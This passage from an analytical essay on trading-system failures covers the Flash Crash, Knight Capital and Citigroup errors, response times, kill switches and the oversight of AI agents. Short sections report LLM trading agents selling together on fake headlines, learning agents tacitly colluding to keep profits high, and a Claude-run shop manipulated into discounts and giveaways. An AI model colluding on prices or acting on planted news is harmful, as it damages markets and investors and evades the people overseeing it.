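The fund kept selling after the price turned. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the remaining 40,000 or so during the recovery. In the model's terms, the selling continued but *m* had dropped below one. A pause could plausibly have this effect, since for five seconds programs had no new price falls to react to and buy orders could build up. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program but barely enough for a person to notice what has happened, so probably few people had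 time to reconsider.

The pause may not have caused the recovery. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a draft also called *The Flash Crash*, found that a public feed of share trades began running late at about the time the crash started, so traders relying on it saw increasingly old prices for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. Shortly after the pause, when the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed started to label late trades as late, and prices immediately began to recover. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data and returned once they could, in which case the pause might have been unnecessary, or necessary but not enough.

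Aldrich and colleagues call this preliminary and tenuous, and Berman's interviews count against it. Some firms had noticed the delays, but most firms that supplied buy orders for individual shares got their data directly from the exchanges and said the public feed had little effect on their trading. His evidence is weaker for the futures market, because the interviews he described were mainly with firms that traded shares.

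I put most weight on the timing, but there was only one pause, and we can't know what would have happened without it. We also can't tell whether two seconds would have been enough or thirty would have worked better. The pause also came under favourable conditions, because there was no lasting reason for the low prices and anyone who bought at the bottom could expect a profit. If the fall had reflected real bad news, the price might well have resumed falling after the auction.

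The pause also applied only to the E-mini. The collapse in individual stocks mostly came after it, and the separate stops that firms had imposed on themselves made that collapse worse. Berman compared the market to a stadium in which half the people are standing and half are sitting. A 2014 version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more short pauses, each followed by a coordinated reopening, so that buyers and sellers return together. The case for a circuit breaker that covers everyone in a market at once is therefore stronger than the case for each firm switching off separately.

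### What high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data because some of them worked for the CFTC. They could see every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and which of the more than 15,000 accounts were on each side. They picked out the accounts that traded regularly in the three days before the crash but held little at any time. They classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200, as Market Makers. Because they sorted the accounts using data from before the crash, they could check whether either group behaved differently during it.

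The main test compared how much each group bought or sold every second with the price changes in that second and the 20 before it. On the normal days, High Frequency Traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell. In the paper's 2014 version, they bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick (the smallest price step) than in a second when it didn't change, while Market Makers bought about 14 fewer.

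Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the High Frequency Traders' overall pattern while prices were falling on 6 May, although the Market Makers' pattern did change. The High Frequency Traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, compared with the 75,000 that the fund was selling, and shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 they had bought earlier. They had not malfunctioned or switched to a special crash strategy. They kept their holdings small, as usual, when someone had to hold far more to absorb the selling.

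The 2014 version concluded that these firms had made the crash worse but had not caused it. They often took the last contracts available at a price just before it moved. On normal days, they did 34 percent of all aggressive buying (buying that accepts a price already on offer), but 58 percent of the aggressive buying in the last 100 contracts before a price rise. Taking the last contracts speeds up small price moves that soon reverse in a calm market, but it adds to the fall when the market is already falling.

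The study didn't detect a change, but that doesn't prove there was none. Its data cover completed trades but not cancelled orders, so it can't show whether high-frequency firms withdrew their offers to buy, which may matter more than what they traded. High-frequency firms look worse in Berman's account of the stock market, where 17 of them became net aggressive sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45, roughly in line with everyone else, and were considerably less active afterwards.

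### Disagreement about the cause

According to the official account, the fund's order triggered the crash. Critics found this odd because the program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. Berman replied that the order did its damage indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test. Nanex, whose theory about Knight turned out to be mostly wrong, argued that the fund had never sent orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained the fund's own trading records, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

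Menkveld and Yueshen proposed a different mechanism in a third paper, *The Flash Crash*. Normally, if futures become cheap in Chicago, arbitrageurs buy them and sell the matching shares elsewhere, so a large seller can draw on buyers in many markets. They found suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, leaving the fund to rely on buyers in a single market. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the stocks whose prices first diverged between trading venues were also the first to crash. This account challenges the official emphasis on the order itself, since the same order might have done much less harm if arbitrage had been working. The explanations are partly compatible, though, because losing outside buyers is one way *m* could rise above one.

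In 2015 the American government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders with no intention of trading, to mislead others. Aldrich and colleagues examined the orders displayed in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond. They found that large imbalances at prices far from the current one, where Sarao had placed his orders, had almost no relationship with later price moves. They concluded that he very probably hadn't caused the crash, and that the fund's order combined with an already unsettled market was enough to explain it. But they could not rule out that some firms' programs had responded to his orders, because the code of those programs is private.

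### Would AI trading agents move together?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, has used the Flash Crash as an example in arguments about AI. The trading programs of 2010 came from many different firms and mostly followed fixed rules. AI agents may be less varied, because many run on the same few large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. By September 2026, the online broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

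Wang and Saxena gave three LLMs from different developers a position in one stock and recorded what they did. All three sold everything after reading a fake headline. They did the same after reading a fake press release that in 2000 had cut the market value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market containing hundreds of agents that followed the recorded decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run.

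The experiment with the fake headline involved very little feedback. The agents all read the same news, each sold its whole position in one order, and the orders arrived within a single decision cycle. They would have sold even if they could not see one another's trades. A second experiment, without a fake headline, is closer to the 2010 crash. Wang and Saxena started a crash of about the same size as the one in 2010 and added 400 agents based on a model that sells when prices fall. With these agents, the drop grew from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

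None of the 300 headline runs triggered the trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks. Combining automatic halts that bypassed the LLM with fixed loss limits outside it removed both effects. But the simulation assumes much of what we want to find out. Its agents act alike because they copy a small set of recorded decisions, whereas real agents would have different owners, instructions, holdings and timing. Selling on a convincing hoax isn't unique to AI, since human investors sold Emulex shares because of one.

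Some separate evidence suggests that different models make similar judgments. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which predictions of share prices moved together across eight LLMs, and another in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation ρ, the standard formula for this equivalent number is 10 / (1 + 9ρ), so 1.4 implies a high correlation of about 0.68. They also cite work by Ross and colleagues in which LLM traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced a stock together, and more capable models acted more alike. That last finding is worrying if it holds up, because it suggests that better models won't solve the problem by themselves.

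Similar strategies can cause trouble without any AI. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, cite August 2007, when forced selling by one or more large funds spread losses to other funds whose only connection to them was a similar portfolio. In their simulation of two crowded AI traders, the risk of both suffering large losses together rose from 39.2 to 79.3 percent, but the simulation used invented data and is weak evidence of how likely this is in practice.

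They also summarise work by Dou and colleagues on agents that learn to trade by trial and error. In a 2025 study, such agents learned to keep their profits artificially high without communicating or being instructed to cooperate. In a 2026 study, depending on the market, they sometimes learned to ride price bubbles together, which made the market less stable, and sometimes failed to coordinate, which made it more stable.

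## How long people took to respond

The pause that preceded the recovery in the Flash Crash lasted five seconds and needed no human decision. Knight's fault ran until people ended it, which took about 45 minutes. To see where those minutes went, it helps to divide up the fault's *stopping time*, meaning the time from its start to the moment its actions cease. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to know what to do, and decide to do it. The action then has to take effect:

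stopping time = noticing + understanding + deciding + taking effect

Suppose an online shop's pricing program starts selling $200 phones for $20 at noon. A manager notices the odd sales at 12:10 and traces them to the program by 12:25. At 12:40 the owner gives her permission to close the site, and it goes offline at 12:42. The stopping time is 42 minutes, and a faster way of closing the site would save at most two of them. Letting her close the site without asking the owner would have saved 15 minutes, and a policy of closing first and looking for the cause afterwards would have saved another 15.

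A person's reaction time is only a small part of an organisation's response time. Someone who is watching for a signal and already knows what to do can press a button in under a second. The organisation also needs time to get the problem to somebody who understands it and has the authority to act.

### Knight's morning

The times below come from the SEC's order and from press reports.

| Time | What happened | Part of the stopping time |
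|---|---|---|
| From about 8:01 | An internal system sends 97 error e-mails before the market opens | A missed chance to notice early |
| 9:30 | The fault starts, and senior staff see unexpected positions building up | Noticing |
| About 9:35 | The New York Stock Exchange calls Knight | Noticing |
| Not published | Staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading | Understanding |
| Not published | Staff remove the new code from seven working servers | A decision based on a wrong diagnosis |
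| About 10:15 | The erroneous orders stop | Taking effect |

The e-mails came from orders that customers wanted Knight to trade before the official opening. Each message named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". They went to a group of Knight's staff every 55 seconds on average until 9:30. The first messages named the defective code an hour and a half before it did any damage, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. A reader would also have needed to know what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight stopped using it. According to the SEC, nobody used the messages to diagnose the problem after the opening either, when the name would have been most useful.

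When the market opened, senior staff saw on Knight's main risk monitor that positions were building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from, because the account held positions from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The monitor gave no automatic alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so the person looking at it had to know the limit already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning.

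Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that some Knight employees and exchange officials noticed the erratic orders in the first minutes and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers. The exchange's chief executive said it had contacted the firm "within minutes" of the opening. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal report whose unnamed sources said that exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35 to ask about unusual price swings in dozens of stocks, and that Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to find where in their systems the problem was.

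Knight left the search for the cause mainly to its technology team, which worked on the router while it was still connected to the market. The team's best-known step was to remove the new code from the seven servers that had it. This probably looked sensible, because the trouble had started on the code's first day of use and going back to the previous version is a standard response to a bad update. But the team had the wrong explanation. The previous version contained Power Peg, so removing the new code made the fault worse by letting more customer orders set Power Peg off.

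### Who ended it

Accounts differ on who stopped Knight's trading. The Wall Street Journal reported that the exchange called several times and then decided to shut the firm off. The SEC's order refers to the moment "that Knight stopped sending the orders", which suggests the firm stopped them itself. Nanex's theory, which was largely mistaken, also held that someone at Knight stopped the program.

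Both versions could be true. An exchange can refuse a firm's orders only on its own markets, and Knight's router also sent orders to other venues. The New York Stock Exchange may have cut Knight off shortly before 10:00, and Knight may have stopped the remaining orders at about 10:15. This would fit the sharp fall in volume after 9:58, since those figures cover only that exchange. But this is a guess, because neither account gives a time for the exchange's decision. The SEC's phrase is also a passing remark in an order about Knight's controls, and the SEC may not have been trying to settle the question.

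If the exchange did act first, an outsider with no access to Knight's systems reached a decision before the firm did. The exchange only needed to know that the orders were wrong and that Knight couldn't explain them, not which server was faulty.

### Why the response took so long

The fault lasted about 45 minutes, and pressing a button takes about a second. Even if we allow five minutes for noticing the fault and one minute for a shutdown to take effect, 39 minutes remain, and faster reactions would have made almost no difference to that time. The delay must have come mostly from understanding the fault and deciding what to do, although the public record doesn't show how long each took.

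David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that a delay of even a minute or two would have surprised him. Others in the industry asked where the "off" switch was. If Knight had no quick way to disconnect the router, some of the 39 minutes would have been spent getting a shutdown to take effect. But that seems unlikely to explain much of the delay, because staff removed software from seven servers during the fault, and people who can do that can usually also shut the servers down.

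Staff could have stopped the router without knowing what was wrong, but somebody had to accept the consequences. The router normally accounted for 1 percent or more of all trading in listed American shares, so disconnecting it over a false alarm would have left many customers' orders unfilled on the first day of a new programme. Staff who hoped to find the cause within a few minutes had a reason to keep looking before they disconnected it.

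By a rough calculation, they should probably have stopped anyway. Suppose that disconnecting the router at 9:35 would have cost $5 million in lost business and compensation, an invented figure, whether or not the fault was real. Suppose also that the loss grew as the 3/2 power of time, so that waiting from 9:35 to 9:40 cost about $31 million. Waiting would have cost nothing if the alarm was false, but $36 million if the fault was real, because the firm would have lost the $31 million and still had to disconnect. Waiting was therefore the better choice only if the probability of a real fault was below 5/36, or about 14 percent.

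By 9:35 the exchange was on the phone with Knight, and the positions were probably more than a hundred times the account's limit. The probability of a real fault was surely far above 14 percent. But nobody at Knight could easily have done this calculation at the time, because the monitor was lagging and nobody knew the loss rate, which is a reason to make the decision beforehand. Knight had no procedures for serious incidents, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A rule such as "if positions exceed ten times the limit and nobody can explain them within two minutes, disconnect" would have spared staff most of the work of understanding the problem and deciding what to do that morning.

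### Events too fast for anyone

Some market events end before a person could respond, whatever the rules. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) looked for very short crashes and spikes in individual stock prices. According to the technology website Gizmodo, their definition required the price to tick at least ten times in a row in the same direction and move by more than 0.8 percent (more than 16 cents for a $20 stock), all within 1.5 seconds.

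Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 of these events between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the market. An earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports that the pattern changed abruptly at short durations, with crashes becoming frequent below 650 milliseconds and spikes below 950 milliseconds. They interpreted this as a move from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase", in which trading programs mostly respond to one another.

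Later work supports the speed of these events but casts doubt on the explanation that programs were reacting to one another. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found 5,529 events in large American stocks during 2007 and 2008. They reasoned that such reactions should move the price in many small steps, whereas one large order would move it in a single jump. In 57 percent of the crashes and 60 percent of the spikes, one order, which a person could have sent, moved the best available price by at least half a percent. Stocks with few standing orders were also more vulnerable. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 such events in 2008, compared with nine for Apple, whose shares had standing orders at nearly every price.

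Braun and colleagues concluded that their results did not support those of Johnson and colleagues, but their data recorded times only to the nearest second, which seriously limits a study of events this short. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, had much finer data and found a similar pattern. They counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although a third of the 2021 events happened on one day, 28 January, when short sellers rushed to buy back shares. The biggest jumps tended to occur with little trading, which suggests a brief shortage of standing orders. They don't rule out other causes, but it now looks doubtful that machines reacting to one another produce most of these events.

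Nobody could have intervened within 1.5 seconds, whether one order or a hundred programs moved the price. But a fault this fast is a serious problem only if it can also do a lot of damage in that time, and most of these events were small. In the 2007–2008 data, the average price move was about 1.5 percent, and fewer than 2 percent of the moves exceeded 5 percent.

Knight's fault lasted at least 1,800 times as long as any of these events, so the argument about understanding and authority applies to Knight but not to them. The Flash Crash was an intermediate case, because its steepest fall took about four and a half minutes. That is long enough for a person to press a button, but probably too short for most organisations to decide to do so.

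### Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022

A different part of the stopping time caused most of the delay when Citigroup's London trading business made a mistake ten years after Knight. Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), published accounts of the mistake when they fined the firm a combined £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the timing almost to the second, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds detail on the warnings.

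A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. The field the trader used to check the value should have shown this, but its price feed was down and the software substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore displayed minus 58 million, which looked close enough to what the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

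At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. The PRA counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click, without having to scroll down. A warning about the order's total size was near the bottom of the list, but it omitted the total because of the missing data. A final confirmation window then showed about $196 billion, the amount left after the hard blocks, and the trader clicked "OK".

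Reading 711 warnings at two seconds each would take nearly 24 minutes, longer than the whole episode, so the trader was unlikely to have reviewed them properly before clicking. Missing the error in the final confirmation is harder to excuse, because the message was short and showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The notices don't establish why the trader missed it, but the PRA's remark that traders could click through the pop-ups "with ease" suggests that the problem went beyond one careless person.

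The program began selling at 08:56:40 and generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier. That desk did not escalate the alerts. As European share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why, although their own monitoring system showed the explanation. One European index was down just over 4 percent within five minutes of the start of the selling. A separate monitoring team used a system that had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, after the selling was over, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

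The trader found the error at 09:07, apparently by luck. According to the PRA, the trader had opened a risk system to check a junior colleague's entry for the original client trade. The system should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, saw the mistake, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 "after several attempts". By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

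| | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | At most about 5 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Understanding, deciding and taking effect | About 40 minutes | About 3½ minutes |
| Stopping time | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Loss | About $460 million | $48 million |

At Citigroup, the trader who caused the problem also noticed it. The trader knew which order to look at, understood the mistake as soon as it appeared on the screen, and had the authority to cancel the order. Nobody at Knight was in that position, because several people had made the mistakes there over nine years. This suggests that organisations respond much faster to an error somebody has just made than to one already in their systems.

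Citigroup also had more time. Its program was designed to spread the selling over the rest of the day, and other controls suspended most of the orders while it ran. In 14 minutes the program sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it started with. A program that sold as fast as it could would have done far more damage before 09:07.

In May 2018, the Citigroup desk that would cover for the absent team in 2022 had already missed an alert that an exchange had rejected a large sell order, because the monitoring system did not rank alerts by size. The matching purchase still went through, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Citigroup promised improvements, but in 2022 nobody acted on the alerts about the largest orders.

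### Thirty minutes without the operators

People can be trained to act faster, or systems can be designed on the assumption that people will be slow, as in the nuclear industry. In several countries, the design rules for nuclear power stations do not let a safety case depend on operators acting in the first minutes after a fault. This period varies by country and type of plant, and 30 minutes is common. Automatic systems have to shut the reactor down, which takes seconds, and keep it cool until the period ends.

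Operators may act sooner, but the 30-minute rule prevents designers from counting on it. The time is mainly for working out what has gone wrong, since dozens of alarms can sound after a fault and different faults can produce similar readings. A rushed response can also be worse than none. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically, and within minutes the operators cut back the flow of water because their instruments led them to think the system was too full. It was losing water through a stuck valve. Knight's staff made a similar mistake when they removed the new code from the working servers.

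The same idea applies to trading systems. If a firm can afford to lose *L* and assumes that its staff will need a time *T* to stop a fault, its system must not be able to lose money faster than *L*/*T*. Suppose Knight had been willing to lose $15 million on a software fault and had assumed a 30-minute response. Its router would have needed a maximum loss rate of $500,000 a minute, about a twentieth of the average on 1 August. Assuming a five-minute response would have allowed $3 million a minute, but the firm would then have depended on its staff stopping the fault within five minutes, which neither Knight nor Citigroup did.

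The rule is easier to follow in a nuclear power station than on a trading floor. A reactor that is shut down and cooled is in a well-understood safe state, and engineers have spent decades listing the ways it can fail. A trading firm that stops its router still holds whatever the router bought, and slowing the router enough to allow for a 30-minute response might make it useless for ordinary business. But a firm that designs for a slow response must at least state how long it expects people to take, which Knight apparently never did.

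### People approving what AI agents do

The obvious way to avoid a long delay in stopping an AI agent is to have a person approve each action before the agent takes it. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that existing regulation did not anticipate autonomous agents and that relying on a person to oversee every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". This is more a forecast than a description of finance today, since she also said that consumers mostly use agents for recommendations and make the purchase themselves, and that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

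The forecast is plausible because an agent can act faster than a person can carefully review its actions. Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds and a careful review takes 30 seconds. Each agent would need three full-time reviewers, and it would probably be cheaper to have them do the work themselves. In an eight-hour day, the agent would take 2,880 actions. If one in a thousand were harmful, a reviewer would have to find about three among nearly 3,000 that looked much the same. A reviewer who spent two seconds on each could finish in about an hour and a half, but would mostly be approving actions without evaluating them.

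Agents are also taking on longer jobs. Breeden cites estimates that the length of the software tasks the best models can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. At the faster rate, task length grows eightfold in a year. An agent that can work longer without help will usually take more actions between the times a person would naturally check on it.

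People can keep up if they review actions less often or review only the important ones, but both approaches have failed in trading. Citigroup's trader approved hundreds of orders with two clicks. The bank's monitoring team reviewed only the alerts that passed a filter, which had removed nearly all of the relevant ones. Knight's system sent e-mails about a real fault to people who had no reason to open them. AI agents might do better if they explain their plans clearly, but a person who approves a batch of actions depends on the summary being right, just as Citigroup's trader depended on the field that displayed minus 58 million.

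The alternative is to let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong, which only works if someone notices the problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its office for a month. The business lost money, partly because Claude kept selling novelty metal cubes for less than they cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. Nothing obviously broke at a particular moment, as it did at Knight at 9:30. A cheap sale or a discount can be good business, so the mistake was only clear from the pattern.

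A later version had better oversight tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. It did much better in Anthropic's office, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. These experiments suggest that people could take days or weeks to notice an agent's errors when those errors resemble ordinary decisions. They also suggest that extra supervision that works in one place may not work in another, particularly where people are trying to exploit the agent. They don't measure how well people can interrupt an agent, because the organisers wanted to see what would happen and had little reason to step in over such small sums.

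The law still relies heavily on human oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limitations and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The button shortens only the last part of the stopping time, and the duty to make systems understandable is much harder to meet. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to run largely without people. They also point out that many agents won't count as high-risk, and that the EU has postponed the duties for those that do until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

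## Automatic limits and kill switches

An automatic control, unlike a stop button, can remove the time people spend noticing a fault, understanding it and deciding what to do, because someone has already written the decision into software. Knight had a few such controls, but none could block the orders its router was sending.

### Three kinds of control

A *pre-trade limit* is an automatic check that stops an order from leaving the firm if it would breach a set threshold. Brokers and exchanges can run similar checks on the orders they receive. A *circuit breaker* is an automatic pause in trading, such as the five-second pause in 2010, triggered by a price movement or another measured condition. A *kill switch* is a command, from a person or a program, that blocks a system's new orders and cancels its pending ones.

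Suppose a firm caps its position in any one stock at 10,000 shares, and a faulty program that already holds 9,900 tries to buy 200 more. A pre-trade limit rejects the order. A circuit breaker pauses everyone's trading in that stock, but only after the price has moved far enough. A kill switch stops all of the program's trading, including any orders that were fine, once it receives a command.

| Control | What sets it off | Who holds it | What it stops |
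|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order that would breach a threshold | Firm, broker or exchange | That order |
| Circuit breaker | A price movement or other measured condition | Usually the exchange | Everyone's trading in a stock or market, for a set time |
| Kill switch | A command from a person or a program | Firm, broker or exchange | All new and pending orders from one program, desk or firm |

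The categories overlap a little, because a program can trigger a kill switch when a desk's losses pass a set amount, much like a limit. But a pre-trade limit leaves the system running after it blocks an order, while a kill switch keeps the system off until somebody turns it back on. None of these controls gets rid of shares the firm has already bought.

The several checks an order may pass on its way to the market give less protection than their number suggests. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), published two months after Knight's fault, draws on interviews with more than 30 industry people and companies. Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies, because every check delays the order. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchanges' checks, which didn't catch every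 erroneous order.

Runaway programs were also more common than the researchers had expected. Of those they interviewed, two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the firms trading their own money, and every exchange had experienced at least one. At one firm, someone trying to fix the code behind the first runaway program introduced the bug that caused the second.

### What Knight lacked

Most of Knight's checks came too early in the order path to catch the errors. According to the SEC, Knight looked for erroneous orders in the software that received customers' orders, the system that managed them and the system that filled some of them internally, all of which came before the router. The 212 parent orders that set off the fault were valid, so these checks would not have stopped them. The errors began inside the router, and Knight had no adequate check after that point.

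The router had one control of its own, a limit on price. It prevented an order from bidding more than 9.5 percent above the best offer when the order arrived, or from selling more than 9.5 percent below the best bid. But the limit did not apply to orders that Knight had received before the market opened and meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of this kind. The fault was in the quantity of shares, so even if the limit had applied, the router could still have bought any number within the price range.

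A better check would have compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. If a customer wants 300 shares, such a check blocks the fourth child order of 100, so Knight isn't left with unwanted shares. The counting function in Power Peg did this job until Knight's programmers moved it. A separate check outside the router would have survived that change. Another part of Knight's order-handling system had the necessary information.

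Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that could automatically block orders. Some trading groups had position limits, but these didn't count orders still waiting in the market. A group with a $10 million limit, $9 million of positions and $5 million of waiting orders would have appeared to be within its limit, even though filling those orders could bring it to $14 million a moment later.

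The unwanted shares went into the 33 Account, which senior staff saw filling up that morning. The account had a $2 million limit on its long and short positions added together, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block an order.

Knight already had working loss limits in one of its trading groups, whose strategies shut down automatically when their losses passed a set amount. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its market-making desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on a Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system to stop quoting after a trade and added the test data to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing only the exact problem it had just had, and I think that criticism is fair.

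### How soon a $2 million limit would have acted

Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.46 million a second. At that pace, a $2 million limit would have stopped the router after about 0.8 seconds.

The early pace was probably slower, because only one of the eight servers was faulty at first and trading volume took several minutes to climb. If the router started at an eighth of the average pace, it would have reached the limit in about 6.5 seconds. Even at a hundredth of the average pace, it would have reached the limit in about 81 seconds, well before the exchange called at about 9:35.

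Knight eventually lost about seven cents on each dollar of unwanted positions. At that rate, it would have lost $140,000 on $2 million of positions. The loss would probably have been smaller, because positions that small would hardly have moved prices.

This calculation assumes that the limit used up-to-date figures. Knight's risk monitor fell behind that morning, so a limit that relied on it would have fallen behind too. The table shows how much Knight would have lost with different delays, at the average pace and the same seven cents on the dollar.

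| Delay in the position figures | Unwanted positions when trading stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| 5 seconds | $14 million | $1 million |
| 1 minute | $150 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $741 million | $51 million |

It also assumes that Knight could have operated with a $2 million limit on ordinary days. The SEC's order doesn't show how close the account usually came to that limit. If the account often went over $2 million on busy mornings, Knight would have had to raise the limit, but this would have made little difference. At the average pace, a $20 million limit would have stopped the router after about 8 seconds, with a loss of about $1.4 million, and a $200 million limit would have stopped it after 81 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million.

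A limit on the whole firm would have triggered much later. Knight normally held several billion dollars of long and short positions, so a firm-wide limit would have needed a lot of headroom. With $1 billion of headroom, the router could have run for nearly seven minutes and lost about $69 million. The limit on the account works better because the account was supposed to be nearly empty, so a large position in it almost certainly meant something had gone wrong.

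The Chicago Fed listed controls that might have contained the loss, including position limits, a kill switch, a cap on the number of orders in a given period, and a limit on losses. I doubt the loss limit would have worked quickly, because a faulty program can show a paper profit until it stops buying. An order cap doesn't have this problem, but a market maker has to set it high enough for its busiest legitimate minutes.

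### The market access rule

American regulations already required such limits. Brokers had to comply with most of the SEC's market access rule from July 2011, a year before the fault, and with the rest from that November. The rule requires controls that systematically prevent orders from exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also prevent erroneous orders, meaning those that fall outside reasonable limits on price or size or appear to be duplicates. Each broker has to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply.

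Knight had gone through these steps. Its compliance department listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight satisfied the rule. The department did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the firm's main risk monitor could not block an order. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is not what the rule requires. The SEC attributed the wording to a drafting error that he hadn't noticed.

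A rule that requires "reasonably designed" controls leaves each firm to work out how its own systems might fail. Knight checked that its existing controls worked, but those checks could not identify the controls it lacked. The SEC could identify them only after the router malfunctioned.

The European Union's rules are more specific about stopping trading. Since January 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have had to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every trading venue they use in an emergency. The rules also require these firms to set pre-trade limits on the price, value and number of orders, and trading venues to have a kill function of their own. Knight's staff would have found such a tool useful, but they would still have had to decide to use it.

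Controls also offer less protection if traders can override them. Citigroup had both pre-trade limits and a way to cancel orders in 2022, but its trader could click through most of the limits. Many firms may lack even these controls for AI. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, in which 72 percent of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The figure is hard to interpret because a bank counted in it might have one and not the other.

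### Switches at the exchanges

In September 2012 a group of American exchanges and other market bodies proposed a control that would work even if a firm's own controls failed. The Industry Working Group (2012) pointed out that the existing circuit breakers had not stopped Knight in time because prices had not moved enough. The SEC found that 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent, but the breakers then in force for large stocks responded to a 10 percent move within five minutes, and a stock can move that far over 45 minutes without triggering one.

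The group therefore suggested measuring a firm's positions instead of prices. Each exchange would add up the size of a firm's net position in every stock, whether long or short. In the group's example, a firm that is $600 long in one stock and $400 short in another has an exposure of $1,000. Knight's exposure on this measure was $6.65 billion, whereas subtracting its short positions from its long ones would have given $350 million.

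The exchange would automatically alert the firm when its exposure reached a certain percentage of its limit. The firm could then raise the limit if it had a good reason. If the firm exceeded the limit, the exchange would cut off its trading until an authorised person at the firm confirmed verbally that trading could resume.

One weakness is that each exchange sees only its own trades. Suppose Knight's orders had been split equally among four exchanges, each with a limit of $100 million. Knight could have built up $400 million of unwanted positions before all four cut it off. At the average pace, that would have taken about 2.7 minutes and lost about $28 million, far less than the actual $460 million but 200 times the loss with the $2 million limit. The group also wanted to study a single market-wide count, run by the clearing agencies that settle trades.

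Flanagan (2012) reports in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* that BATS and Direct Edge introduced automatic and manual kill switches around the end of November, and that BATS did the same on its European exchange. Large exchanges now commonly offer such switches. A firm that sets its own limit can still set it too high to be useful, which was one of the complaints Flanagan reported at the time.

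### Shutting off healthy trading

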